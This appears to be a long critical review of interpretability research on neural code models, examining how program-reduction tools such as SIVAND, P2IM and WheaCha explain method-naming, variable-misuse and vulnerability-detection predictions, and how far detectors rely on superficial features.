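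Variable names have a similar effect for the Transformer. By the same 30% estimate, names that SIVAND had to keep make up about four fifths of the average reduced program. If the attention scores ranked all variable names first and everything else at random, the overlap would be about 82%, close to the measured 86%. Rabin and colleagues don't report how many of the high-attention tokens were variable names, but it would be natural for a model that has to point at variables to give them high attention. The two sets matched completely in more than 550 of the bug-free functions, as one would expect if SIVAND had left little besides the names.

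Of Rabin and colleagues' two judgements on code2vec, the comparison with chance favours the one that calls the agreement poor.

### The `mtime` example

A small Python function illustrates what the variable-misuse models needed. It is meant to read a file's modification time, but the third line contains an artificial bug, `mtime` in place of `name`:

```
def modified_time(self, name):
  try:
    file = open(self._path(mtime))
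    ...
```

The next lines read a number from the file into `mtime` and close the file. If an error occurs, an `except` branch sets `mtime` to `None`. The function then returns `mtime`.

When Python reaches the third line, `mtime` has no value yet. This causes an error, which the `except` branch catches, so the function always returns `None`. A programmer could spot the bug by noticing that the function never uses its parameter `name` and that it uses `mtime` before assigning it.

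Both models found the bug. For the recurrent network, SIVAND reduced the function to this:

```
self, name)
file(self._path(mtime)
mtime(file()
file
mtime
return mtime
```

For the Transformer, it left a different fragment:

```
def modified_time(self, name)
file(self(mtime
mtime = file
file
mtime
mtime
```

Rabin and colleagues see traces of the programmer's explanation in both. The recurrent network's version keeps the call that passes `mtime` to `_path`, which is unlikely when `name` is nearby. The Transformer's version keeps the later assignment to `mtime`, which is out of place after the variable has been used.

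But a person would find these fragments harder to read than the original function, while the models apparently handled them no worse. Rabin and colleagues conclude from this and the large reductions elsewhere that the models respond to the presence or absence of specific patterns and depend little on a function's overall structure and content.

The example supports only part of that conclusion. Both fragments contain all ten variable occurrences from the original function, in the same order, because SIVAND could not delete them. SIVAND tested only the other tokens. The first fragment keeps eleven of these, including `_path` and the brackets around `mtime`, and the second keeps eight, including the equals sign. The Transformer's fragment also keeps the function's name, `modified_time`, which is similar in meaning to `mtime`, but the researchers don't use the name in their explanation.

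Both fragments thus contain the clue that `name` is never used, whether or not the models relied on it. More generally, the sequence of variable names is a kind of summary of the whole function, since it shows which variables occur, how often and in what order. A model could use all of this and still need almost no syntax. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the models can do without most of the syntax than that they ignore the function as a whole.

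### Shortcuts and real programming patterns

Rabin and colleagues point out that these shortcuts still capture meaningful programming patterns, and they do not conclude that the models are "frauds". An unused parameter, for example, is not a syntax error, but it is a reasonable sign of a mistake. A model must also learn many such patterns to choose among hundreds of thousands of method names or find bugs in millions of functions. On this view, the models found simple solutions to the narrow tasks they were given.

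They worry that small edits to the code can easily change predictions based on so few features. They suggest that training one model on many different tasks might prevent such shortcuts, but they leave the question open because the same shortcuts might work for several tasks, especially when the bugs are artificial.

Other work on variable misuse suggests that artificial bugs are indeed a problem. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) took CuBERT, a Transformer already trained on a large amount of code, and trained it further to detect randomly inserted bugs. The detector was close to perfect on a test set with bugs of the same kind. When real bugs from GitHub replaced the artificial ones in the test set, precision (the share of the detector's warnings that were right) fell by 7%, and recall (the share of bugs it found) fell by 56%.

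When they also added a large amount of correct code, to reflect how rare bugs are in practice, precision was only 3%. This figure is less relevant here, because if there are 2,000 correct functions for every buggy one, even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false warnings than true ones. The fall in recall is more informative, since it came from changing the bugs themselves. It fits the idea that the detector had learned patterns typical of artificial bugs, but He and colleagues did not reduce any programs, so they can't say which patterns.

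### Key features of a method name

Each reduced program concerns only one prediction, so in their study of SIVAND-Perses, Rabin and colleagues looked for tokens that recur across many methods with the same name. They reduced correctly predicted methods for the ten most frequent names in the test set. They called a token a key feature of a name if it appeared in at least half of that name's reduced programs. The table shows the key features for seven of the names.

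| Name | code2vec | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| `main` | `void`, `String`, `args`, `System`, `Exception` | `void`, `String`, `args` |
| `equals` | `boolean`, `Object`, `return`, `o`, `obj` | `boolean`, `Object`, `Override`, `o`, `obj` |
| `hashCode` | `int`, `Override`, `result`, `final`, `prime` | `int`, `result`, `Override`, `prime` |
| `setUp` | `void`, `throws`, `Exception`, `super`, `setUp` | `void` |
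| `execute` | `void`, `throws`, `BuildException`, `super`, `execute` | `void`, `super`, `execute` |
| `init` | `void`, `throws`, `ServletException` | `void` |
| `get` | `T`, `throw`, `key`, `return` | none |

Many of these are sensible clues. A Java program starts in a method called `main`, whose parameter is usually an array of strings called `args`. A common template for `hashCode` uses the variable names `result` and `prime`. The lists for `setUp` and `execute` include the method's own name, which suggests the same kind of copying as in the `onCreate` example.

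Other entries may reflect Java's grammar more than the model. A Java method needs a return type, so a reducer that respects the grammar must keep `void`. This is the only key feature code2seq has for both `setUp` and `init`, so the model must have told them apart using other tokens that varied from one method to the next. The same may be true of `get`, since methods with that name return many different things. We therefore can't conclude from a short list that the model needs little evidence, or from an empty one that it hasn't learned the name. Across the ten names, SIVAND-Perses left 238 candidate tokens, of which only 47 met the 50% threshold.

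An earlier version of the study, *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, 2022), takes the list of tokens for `main` to mean that a program containing them is more likely to be named `main`. The later version says only that it "may" mean this. The caution is justified, because the lists give the proportion of reduced `main` methods that contain `args`, not the proportion of methods containing `args` that the models would name `main`.

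The sample may also have been fairly uniform. When the researchers used ddmin instead of Perses, the key features of `equals` included `Stock`, which looks like a class name from one project. Many of the sampled methods must have been closely related for `Stock` to appear in half of the reduced programs, unless the researchers applied the threshold loosely.

### Renaming the key variables

To test whether the key features matter in complete programs, Rabin and colleagues replaced every occurrence of one variable with `var` and checked whether the model's prediction changed. This renaming does not affect what the program does. They ran this test for all variables in the original programs, for those on the key list, and for the variables in the reduced programs.

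They compare the key variables with all variables, a group that includes the key variables. Comparing the key variables with the rest is more informative, and subtraction gives the figures. With SIVAND-Perses and code2seq, 93 of the 658 renamings in the original programs changed the prediction. Key variables accounted for 211 of the renamings and 80 of the changes. That leaves 447 renamings of other variables with 13 changes, a rate of 2.9%. The table gives the rates for both reducers.

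| Reducer and model | All variables | Key variables | Other variables | Variables in reduced programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ddmin, code2vec | 11.8% | 14.8% | 6.6% | 30.9% |
| ddmin, code2seq | 13.0% | 19.2% | 2.3% | 50.2% |
| Perses, code2vec | 10.6% | 18.1% | 6.6% | 46.6% |
| Perses, code2seq | 14.1% | 37.9% | 2.9% | 65.0% |

The contrast is much stronger than in the published comparison. For code2seq with SIVAND-Perses, renaming a key variable was 13 times as likely to change the prediction as renaming another variable. For code2vec, it was between two and three times as likely. This is decent evidence that the names in the key lists influence the models on ordinary, complete code.

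The researchers drew up the lists from reductions of frequent methods and apparently tested them on the same methods, so it's unclear how well the lists would work on new methods. They also didn't compare the lists with a simpler one, such as the most common variable names in methods called `equals`. Since names like `obj` and `args` are conventional, a frequency count might have found many of the same names without any reduction.

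Most renamings, even of key variables, did not change the prediction. With code2vec and SIVAND-Perses, 82% of the key-variable renamings left it unchanged. A variable can thus appear in at least half of the reduced programs for a name and still be unnecessary in most of the complete ones, presumably because the rest of the method contains enough other evidence.

The highest rate, 65%, comes from renaming variables in programs that SIVAND-Perses had already reduced for code2seq. Rabin and colleagues take the high rates on reduced programs as a sign that the key features are important, but this is weak evidence. Unless syntax stopped the reducer, a 1-minimal program is by construction one deletion away from a different prediction, and a 1-tree-minimal program is one subtree deletion away. We should therefore expect renaming a variable to change the prediction often. This would happen even if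 the model had relied on different tokens in the full program, because the reducer has removed other evidence that might have kept the prediction stable.

The same reasoning applies to the difference between the reducers. Renaming changed more predictions on programs reduced by Perses than on those reduced by ddmin, which Rabin and colleagues count in favour of the features that Perses finds. But Perses also deletes more code, which leaves the model less evidence to make up for the lost name.

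## Can a reduced program show whether a vulnerability detector responds to the vulnerability?

Vulnerability detection is easier to judge than method naming, because some datasets record where each bug is, while there is no agreed list of the tokens that a model should use to name a method. If a detector still predicts "vulnerable" after the reducer has deleted the bug, it must be responding to something else in the reduced program. Suneja and colleagues built P2IM to measure how often this happens.

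P2IM starts with a vulnerable program from the test set that the detector has correctly flagged. It then goes through these steps:

1. The reducer, ddmin, proposes a smaller program by deleting tokens.
2. P2IM rejects this candidate if it doesn't compile or if the detector no longer flags it.
3. A bug checker examines the candidate. P2IM accepts it if it has the original bug or no bug at all, and rejects it if the deletions have introduced a new bug.
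4. When ddmin stops, the checker looks for the original bug in the reduced program.

If the reduced program still contains the bug, P2IM counts this as a sign that the detector has learned to recognise vulnerabilities. Otherwise, it counts the detection as based on irrelevant features.

### A buffer overflow without the overflow

The following function comes from Juliet, the collection of synthetic test programs:

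```
void bad()
{
  wchar_t * data = NULL;
  data = new wchar_t[10];
  {
    wchar_t source[10+1] = SRC_STRING;
    size_t i, sourceLen;
    sourceLen = wcslen(source);
    for (i = 0; i < sourceLen + 1; i++)
    {
      data[i] = source[i];
    }
    printWLine(data);
    delete [] data;
  }
}
```

The array `data` has room for ten wide characters (a character type that takes more than one byte), but `source` holds eleven. The loop copies all eleven, so the last assignment writes past the end of `data`. A convolutional network correctly flagged the function, and P2IM reduced it to this:

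```
void bad()
{
  wchar_t * data = NULL;
  data = new wchar_t[10];
  {
    wchar_t source[10+1] = SRC_STRING;
    size_t i = wcslen(source);
    for (;;)
    {
    }
    (data);
  }
}
```

The reduced program no longer contains the assignment, so nothing can overflow, but the network still predicts "buggy". Suneja and colleagues conclude that this prediction doesn't require the statement where the overflow happens.

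The example shows that the network gives a false alarm on the reduced program, but it is weaker evidence about which of the remaining tokens matter. Under the rules of C++, it seems that deleting any single remaining token would produce code that doesn't compile. The compile check is therefore enough to explain why ddmin stopped here, and the empty loop and the useless `(data);` may have no influence on the network.

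### Signal-aware recall

Suneja and colleagues propose a stricter version of recall, signal-aware recall (SAR). It is the share of vulnerable samples that the detector flags *and* whose reduced program still contains the original bug. They write TP′ for the number of detected samples that keep their bug, FN′ for the number of detected samples that lose it, and FN for the number of samples that the detector missed:

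$$\text{Recall} = \frac{TP' + FN'}{TP' + FN' + FN}, \qquad \text{SAR} = \frac{TP'}{TP' + FN' + FN}.$$

One of their datasets is s-bAbI, which consists of about 475,000 generated C functions and has only one type of vulnerability, the buffer overflow. Out of every 1,000 vulnerable functions in its test set, a graph network flagged 997 and missed 3. After reduction, 627 of the 997 still had their bug and 370 did not. The SAR is thus

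$$\frac{627}{627 + 370 + 3} = 62.7\%.$$

They also used 118,000 functions from Juliet and 6,728 functions from real GitHub projects such as OpenSSL and FFmpeg. The table gives the results for all three datasets. Its last two columns show the share of detected samples that kept their bug (SAR divided by recall) and the average amount of code P2IM deleted.

| Dataset | Model | Recall | SAR | Detections that kept the bug | Code deleted |
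|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | Convolutional | 95.4% | 58.4% | 61% | 41.0% |
| s-bAbI | Recurrent | 95.9% | 59.6% | 62% | 42.7% |
| s-bAbI | Graph | 99.7% | 62.7% | 63% | 41.9% |
| Juliet | Convolutional | 99.9% | 77.0% | 77% | 38.8% |
| Juliet | Recurrent | 98.6% | 76.0% | 77% | 38.9% |
| Juliet | Graph | 99.9% | 76.8% | 77% | 38.9% |
| GitHub | Convolutional | 54.9% | 46.2% | 84% | 45.9% |
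| GitHub | Recurrent | 61.8% | 52.4% | 85% | 45.5% |
| GitHub | Graph | 69.8% | 60.8% | 87% | 43.6% |

The abstract describes a drop in recall "from the high 90s to sub-60s". This fits only two of the nine rows, the convolutional and recurrent networks on s-bAbI. On Juliet, signal-aware recall (SAR) stays above 75%, and on the GitHub functions recall was never close to 90%.

### What would a detector score that flags everything?

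The three networks work in very different ways, but their results on each dataset are almost the same. On Juliet, P2IM deleted between 38.8% and 38.9% of the code for each network, and 77% of each network's detections kept the bug. The samples that kept the bug are also nearly the same across networks, with an overlap of 96.9%. Suneja and colleagues find this overlap surprising and suggest that all three networks picked up the same quirks of the dataset.

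Another explanation is that the networks had little influence on the reductions. In SIVAND's reductions for code2vec, the parse check ruled out far more candidates than the model did. If something similar happened here, ddmin would have made nearly the same deletions for every network, and whether the bug survived would have depended mostly on which deletions compiled.

One of the researchers' examples, the short program with a possible overflow in `buf[b]=1;`, fits this explanation. The reduced program still has the bug, so the detector gets credit under P2IM. But according to Suneja and colleagues, ddmin stopped there because no smaller candidate was a valid program. A detector that flagged every program would have received the same credit.

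SAR therefore needs a baseline. A detector that labels every program vulnerable has a recall of 100%, and its SAR would measure how often the bug remains only because ddmin can't delete it without breaking the code. Suneja and colleagues do not report this baseline. If it were close to 77% on Juliet, a SAR of 77% would be no evidence that a network responds to bugs.

The GitHub results give another reason to want a baseline. The share of detections that kept the bug is highest on these functions, yet the detectors' accuracy on them is only 57 to 60%. It would be strange if the detectors relied more on the vulnerability in real code than in synthetic code and still performed so much worse on real code.

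### Is SAR an upper bound?

Suneja and colleagues describe SAR as an upper bound on how well a detector captures real signs of vulnerability. They argue that ddmin may stop before it reaches the smallest program that keeps the prediction, and that this smallest program might not contain the bug. The detector would then get credit for capturing the bug even though its prediction didn't need it.

Programs that P2IM can't reduce also raise the SAR score. They still contain their bug, so they count in the detector's favour, even if reduction failed only because a Windows header was missing. On Juliet, these programs make up about 14% of the graph network's detections. Excluding them would lower the share of detections that kept the bug from about 77% to about 73%.

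But ddmin can also make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose a detector flags any program that contains either the bug or a certain harmless pattern, and one sample has the pattern in its first half and the bug in its second. ddmin may keep the first half and delete the bug. The sample then lowers SAR, although the detector would have flagged the bug alone. If the bug came first, the same detector would get a higher SAR. The smallest program that the detector still flags might well be the one with the bug, so SAR isn't an upper bound even if we judge detectors by the smallest program.

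SAR *is* an upper bound under a much stricter standard, which counts a detection only if the detector would label as non-vulnerable every bug-free program that compiles and can be made by deleting tokens from the sample. If the reduced program has lost its bug, the detection fails this standard, because the detector still flagged the program. Other detections may fail on programs that ddmin never tried, so the share that meets the standard is at most SAR, assuming the checker makes no mistakes.

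Even a good detector could fail this standard often. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of bug-free candidates, and ddmin tests 50 of them while reducing a sample. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

One false alarm is enough to lose the bug, because P2IM accepts the candidate and continues from a program without the bug. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real ones aren't, so it only illustrates how a search over many candidates can turn a low error rate into a low SAR. A lost bug proves that the detector gives a false alarm on one reduced program, but not that it ignored the bug in the original.

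### How much depends on the bug checker?

P2IM uses Infer, a Facebook program that looks for bugs in code without running it. When Infer's result for the original bug doesn't match the dataset, P2IM compares lines instead and counts the bug as present if part of the buggy line remains. If Infer misses a bug that is still in the reduced program, SAR is too low, which is another reason it may not be an upper bound.

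On the GitHub functions, the checker isn't independent of the labels either, because the labels came from running Infer on each project before and after a fix and comparing its warnings. A false warning from Infer could have led to a "vulnerable" label and later been taken as evidence that the bug had survived the reduction.

An example in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection* (Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) shows how lenient the comparison of lines can be. A Juliet function receives an array, `data`, from its caller and calls `memcpy` to copy ten integers into it from another array, `source`, but `data` may be too small to hold them. The reducer deleted the word `memcpy` and left `(data, source, 10*sizeof(int));`, which copies nothing. The detector still flagged the function. The comparison of lines counts this in the detector's favour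 because much of the buggy line remains.

This follow-up used Infer alone and left out the samples on which its results did not match the dataset. A graph network then had a SAR of 12.8% on Juliet. Bringing back the comparison of lines raised this to 48.4%, while the network's recall stayed at 99.9%. The choice of checker thus changed the SAR far more than the choice of network had in the original experiments.

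Even 48.4% is well below the 76.8% in the first paper, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the follow-up used only about 32,000 Juliet functions and a newly trained network. The 2023 journal version, *Incorporating Signal Awareness in Source Code Modeling*, reports SAR values below 50% for detectors with recall in the high 90s. Interpreting a SAR value therefore requires knowing which checker and samples were used.

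### Vulnerable functions and their patches

A more direct test is to remove the bug from the complete program and leave the rest unchanged. If the detector still flags the program, the bug wasn't necessary for its prediction. Security patches already provide versions of functions with the bug removed.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) collected 13,100 vulnerable functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, along with their patched versions. They took six Transformers already trained on large amounts of code, including CodeBERT, trained them further on Devign, a widely used vulnerability dataset, and tested them without using reduction.

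On Devign's ordinary test set, the six detectors had an average accuracy of 65.7%. On the pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, their average was 43.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best detector reached 52.7%.

Incorrect labels contribute to this result but can't explain why it is so low. When Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the functions that Devign labels as vulnerable, they found a vulnerability in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide on the other 9. If a function never had a bug, a perfect detector would classify both versions as safe and be marked wrong on one of them. Even if none of the 32 doubtful functions had a bug, a perfect detector would still score 84%.

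A detector that gave both versions of each function the same label would score exactly 50%. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so in many pairs it must have flagged the patched version and cleared the vulnerable one. The explanation that Risse and Böhme emphasise, that the detectors can't tell the two versions apart, doesn't account for a score this low. Perhaps patches tend to add code, and the detector had learned to associate longer functions with vulnerabilities. Or the patched functions, which the researchers extracted separately, may have been formatted slightly differently.

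Training on the pairs helped a little. The detectors then averaged 59.8% on new pairs but only 55.9% on the ordinary test set.

Risse and Böhme also made changes that have no effect on whether a function is vulnerable, such as inserting a comment or reordering the parameters. These lowered accuracy on Devign by 2.5 percentage points on average, but adding an empty function and a call to it changed up to 18.1% of predictions from right to wrong, depending on the detector. So irrelevant code can influence these detectors even in complete programs, though most of their correct predictions stay the same.

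### Can a detector do well without understanding the code?

If a much simpler model scores as well as a neural network, doing well on the benchmark doesn't require understanding the code. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a conventional classifier using only the word counts of each function. The table compares its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with the best published result. The second column gives the approximate score of a detector that flags every function, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

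| Dataset | Flagging everything | Word counts | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The BigVul result is the most striking, because word counts alone come close to the best detector even though only 4.5% of the functions count as vulnerable. The word-count classifier's F1 score on Devign is less impressive than it looks, since almost half of the functions are vulnerable and flagging every function would score slightly higher. Its accuracy of 63%, compared with 68% for the best detector, is more informative. On DiverseVul, word counts are almost useless, so the best detector must be using something else, though not necessarily the vulnerability.

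Risse and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved that the best detectors rely on such superficial features. Their experiment shows only that a detector could get high scores on BigVul by relying on them. Like the study of patches, the experiment doesn't involve reduction.

They also raise a problem that affects SAR directly. They examined 300 functions labeled "vulnerable" and found that 151 really were, but it was impossible to tell this from the function alone in any of the 151 cases. For instance, one function divides by its parameter `num_splits`, which is a bug only if another part of the program can pass it zero. They also examined 90 functions labeled "secure" and could invent a context that would make 82 of them vulnerable.

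SAR assumes that a program either contains the bug or doesn't. For most real functions, whether the bug is present depends on code outside the function, which neither the detector nor the reducer is given. Even in Juliet, the function that calls `memcpy` is vulnerable only if its caller passes an array with room for fewer than ten integers. By contrast, the wide-character example contains both array sizes, so it is a fair test of whether a detector can recognise an overflow.

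### Results on larger language models

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*. They used PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset of about 225,000 functions whose test functions are newer than its training functions. Their simple classifier used 23 measurements of a function's syntax, such as the number of loops, local variables and `goto` statements. UniXcoder performed best of the language models they trained on the task, as it had among Risse and Böhme's six detectors on the ordinary test set.

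| Model | F1 score |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 20.7% |
| Code metrics | 20.3% |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 18.6% |
| StarCoder 2 | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% |
| Random guessing | 4.4% |

CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2 have about 7 billion parameters each, more than 50 times as many as UniXcoder, but they did worse than a classifier given the code metrics. Even a classifier given only one metric reached over 90% of the language models' performance.

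Equal scores don't prove that two models use the same information, so Weissberg and colleagues ran further tests. They report that adding the metrics to a language model did not improve it, and that changing the value of a metric tended to shift the model's prediction by a corresponding amount. The second finding is better evidence of what the models respond to, because it comes from changing the code and not just comparing scores. A model could still respond to both the number of loops and the bug itself, but F1 scores of around 20% give little sign that these models recognise many bugs. This study does not use reduction either.

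The result for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, needs more caution because it is weak evidence about newer language models, especially those that can read the rest of the program and test whether a suspected bug is real. GPT-4o is an older model and had to judge single functions, which Risse and colleagues' findings suggest often lack the information needed for that judgment.

### Training detectors to respond to the bug

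Suneja and colleagues also used reduction to improve detectors. In the 2021 follow-up, which led to the conference paper *Code Vulnerability Detection via Signal-Aware Learning* (2023), they reduced the *training* programs with ddmin. The oracle, which this time didn't involve the detector, accepted a smaller program if it compiled and Infer found either the original bug or no bug. They labeled each accepted program according to Infer's result and added it to the training data.

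The detector was therefore trained on many pairs of similar programs, one with the bug and one without. On Juliet, SAR rose from 12.8% to 61.8% when the graph network trained on all the additional programs, while recall stayed above 99%. On s-bAbI, adding half as many reduced programs as original ones brought SAR to almost 96% of recall. Adding ordinary programs instead did not reliably raise SAR on s-bAbI and did not raise it at all on Juliet, so the improvement must come from the reduced programs themselves and not just from more data.

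On the real GitHub functions, the ratio of SAR to recall improved by only 13.3%. Recall improved by 22.1%, which could mean either that the detector got better at finding bugs in complete functions or that it flagged more functions of every kind.

Suneja and colleagues also trained the models on programs ordered from simplest to most complex. This ordering improved the graph network's ratio of SAR to recall on s-bAbI by up to 32%. It did not help the convolutional and recurrent networks, and it had no effect on Juliet unless the researchers combined it with the reduced programs.

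The large gains on synthetic code are hard to interpret because the training programs and the SAR test come from the same procedure, in which ddmin deletes tokens and Infer checks whether the bug is still there. A detector could learn to classify ddmin's typical bug-free outputs correctly without getting better at recognising bugs in complete code.

Risse and Böhme found this kind of problem with their harmless changes. When they applied the same change to the training and test programs, the detectors recovered 69% of the accuracy they had lost on Devign. When they trained on one kind of change and tested on another, the loss was about 30% larger than with no additional training. Contrasting a program with a bug-free version of itself seems more likely to teach a detector something general than inserting comments does. But showing this for signal-aware training would require testing the detectors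 on vulnerable functions and their patches, and Suneja and colleagues report only ordinary test scores and SAR.

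## Is code that suffices for a prediction the code the model used?

Wang and colleagues object that a fragment can pass SIVAND's test without being the reason for the prediction. Their example, an `addItem` method, contains the statement `log("Add item;");`. When they gave the model only this statement, it still predicted `addItem`, so the log message is sufficient, just like the call `mItems.add()`. But when they removed only the message, the prediction stayed the same and the probabilities hardly changed. They conclude that the message can't be the reason for the prediction, since the model doesn't need it.

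Their record of delta debugging on this method shows how easily a reducer could end up with the log message. At one point the reducer split the remaining code into two groups, one containing `mItems` and `add` and the other containing `log` and its text. Each group alone preserved the prediction, and the second failed only because the researchers' oracle also tests for necessity. SIVAND's oracle would have accepted whichever group it tested first.

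Wang and colleagues call the missing necessity test a fundamental flaw in SIVAND. They also report that removing SIVAND's fragments from the original programs almost never changed the prediction. That would be important evidence, but they give it one sentence, without a percentage or a description of the experiment. It also fits poorly with the renaming tests by Rabin and colleagues, in which renaming one key variable in a complete method changed a sizeable minority of predictions. Deleting a whole fragment would presumably change predictions more often.

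If the claim is right, most programs contain enough evidence for the prediction at least twice. Wang and colleagues similarly say elsewhere that the vast majority of programs have several sufficient features. A reduced program is therefore still sufficient for the prediction, but not necessarily *the* reason for it.

### WheaCha's definition

Wang and colleagues call the code responsible for a prediction the "wheat" and the rest the "chaff", hence the name WheaCha. A fragment $f$ of a program $p$ is the wheat if it meets four conditions:

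1. It is part of the program, so its tokens occur in $p$ in the same order.
2. It is sufficient: $M(f) = M(p)$.
3. It is necessary: $M(p \setminus f) \neq M(p)$.
4. It is minimum, meaning that no fragment with fewer tokens meets the first three conditions.

Without the fourth condition, the whole body of a method would count as an explanation of its own prediction. Wang and colleagues use this fact to prove that every prediction has some wheat. Their proof assumes that the model predicts something else for an empty method, and ddmin makes the same assumption about the empty input. A prediction may have more than one wheat, since several fragments can tie for the fewest tokens.

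When the researchers test a fragment "alone", they put it in place of the method's body, and the header can still contain clues. In one example, the wheat of a `sort` method is the single variable name `swapped`, but the program they print is this:

```
void sort(int[] array) { swapped; }
```

An array parameter is also a reasonable clue for sorting, but the definition does not count it because the sufficiency test leaves it in place.

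HuoYan is the researchers' bottom-up search tool. For `addItem`, its first stage keeps `mItems.add(position, genItem());` as both sufficient and necessary. It rejects `List<Obj> mItems = retQueue();` as insufficient and the log message as unnecessary. In the second stage, HuoYan cannot delete or replace `mItems` or `add`, but it deletes both arguments, leaving `mItems.add()`.

Testing whether `mItems.add()` is necessary is awkward, because the arguments `position` and `genItem()` sit below the call in the syntax tree. When HuoYan removes the call from the full method, it attaches them to the method body as separate statements. The model's prediction could change partly because of this stray code. In this example that matters little, since removing the whole statement, arguments included, also changed the prediction. It could matter more when HuoYan has to break up a larger expression. (Wang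 and colleagues retrained the models to check whether unusual inputs distort their results.)

### How small is the wheat?

Wang and colleagues applied HuoYan to four models. Code2vec and seq-GNN, the graph network from the `addItem` example, predict method names. GGNN, another graph network, looks for misused variables in C# code, and CodeBERT writes short descriptions of Java methods. The table gives the average size of the wheat and the average result of delta debugging. Its last column shows how often the wheat consisted only of statements with a single name each. The ranges cover three Java datasets.

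| Model | Tokens in the wheat | Tokens left by delta debugging | Single names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 8.5–9.9 | 14.2–17.1 | 50–59% |
| seq-GNN | 5.7–6.8 | 10.0–14.8 | 64–78% |
| GGNN | 6.8 | 14.2 | 53% |
| CodeBERT | 6.8 | 13.6 | 49% |

Delta debugging found the same fragment as HuoYan for less than 9% of programs and never found a smaller one. Wang and colleagues write that the wheat never exceeds fifteen tokens, but their statistics for a subset of methods include fragments of up to 17 tokens. The wheat is often a single name. For a method called `init`, it is the word `init` from the call `cipher.init(true, params)`, which looks like the same copying as in the `onCreate` example.

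They conclude that all four models rely mainly on names, although for CodeBERT the share is slightly under half. The definition of wheat also favours this result. If a single name and a longer pattern both meet the first three conditions, only the name qualifies, because it is shorter.

The same bias affects their finding about data flow. The two graph networks receive extra edges that show, for example, where a variable last got its value. When Wang and colleagues removed these edges from the wheat, it stopped being sufficient and necessary in at most 2.7% of cases. But a fragment of six tokens has little room for data flow, and a single name has none. A short fragment can therefore usually preserve the prediction without these edges, but the networks may still use them when they process the full program.

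HuoYan's second stage doesn't guarantee the fewest possible tokens, so the researchers also ran a brute-force search on 79,208 methods. The search took almost three months and never found a smaller fragment. To make it feasible, they chose methods with few tokens or a small wheat, and they tested only naming models. This is good evidence that HuoYan finds the smallest fragment that fits its definition, at least in such methods. But the search used the same definition, so it can't show that the definition picks out the code a model used.

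### The comparison with attribution methods

Wang and colleagues then tested whether attribution methods find the wheat by counting the programs in which the highest-scoring part contained the *entire* wheat. The table shows the results for code2vec.

| Method | Top 10% | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| SHAP | 4% | 6% | 55% |
| Attention | 53% | 63% | 69% |

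The criterion is strict, because a method that ranks eight of nine tokens at the top and the ninth at the bottom gets no credit. A random ranking gives some idea of how strict. If the wheat has $k$ tokens and we select a share $q$ of the program at random, the chance of including all of them is roughly

$$q^k.$$

If the wheat has nine tokens, about the average for code2vec, a random ranking would capture all of them 0.2% of the time when we select half the program and 39% of the time when we select nine tenths. Integrated Gradients does much better than chance at half and worse at nine tenths, so it seems to place at least one wheat token near the very bottom more often than a random ranking would. Perhaps some tokens contribute little in the full method and become necessary only when most of the other code is gone.

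It is also unclear which programs the researchers used for GGNN and CodeBERT. They say the comparison includes only the 79,208 programs from the brute-force search, but none of those came from these two models.

Using the brute-force results addresses the concern that an attribution method might have found a better fragment than HuoYan. But the comparison still uses WheaCha's definition as the correct answer. Wang and colleagues call the poor agreement "an expected outcome" because the methods use different criteria.

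*Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, what model behaviour they analyse and how they summarise each feature's influence. WheaCha and SHAP differ on all three. WheaCha deletes code, checks whether the top prediction changes and returns a set of tokens. SHAP, as Wang and colleagues ran it, replaces tokens with vectors of zeros, measures changes in the size of the output and returns scores. When two methods differ this much, we can't tell from their disagreement which one is wrong.

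Two further experiments don't treat the wheat as the correct answer. In a user study, 32 data scientists saw test methods alongside the training methods with the most similar wheat. They rated the accuracy of these explanations at 4.5 out of 5, compared with 1.8 when the researchers chose training methods by similarity of the whole syntax tree. But the researchers had told participants in advance that the technique finds the programs from which the model learned its prediction. Participants couldn't check this, so their ratings measure how convincing the explanations seemed.

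In the other, more informative experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted the wheat of one method into another as dead code, which never runs, to make the model predict the first method's name. They report that this attack worked better than an existing gradient-based one, even against models trained to resist attacks. The wheat can thus influence a prediction when surrounded by unrelated code, not only in an otherwise empty method. The experiment still doesn't show how much the wheat contributed to the prediction in its original method.

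### One cue or two?

An invented method shows what each test can and can't distinguish:

```
void f(Item item) {
  items.add(item);
  log("Add item");
}
```

Suppose a model names this method `addItem`, and we delete or keep each statement whole. The model might follow one of three rules: it responds only to the call, it needs either the call or the message, or it needs both. The table shows what each technique would find.

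| Method | Only the call matters | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ddmin | The call | The call | Both |
| Deleting one cue at a time | Only deleting the call changes the prediction | Neither deletion changes it | Each deletion changes it |
| WheaCha | The call | Both | Both |

When either cue is enough, ddmin returns whichever comes first, here the call. Deleting either cue alone doesn't change the prediction, because the other still supports it, so one could wrongly conclude that neither matters. WheaCha returns both because the prediction changes only when both are removed.

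ddmin therefore can't tell whether the call is the only evidence or whether the message would do as well. WheaCha finds this backup evidence, but it gives the same answer when the model needs both cues. Yet these two cases have opposite consequences for how robust the prediction is. If either cue is enough, the prediction survives the loss of one, and if both are needed, losing either one changes it.

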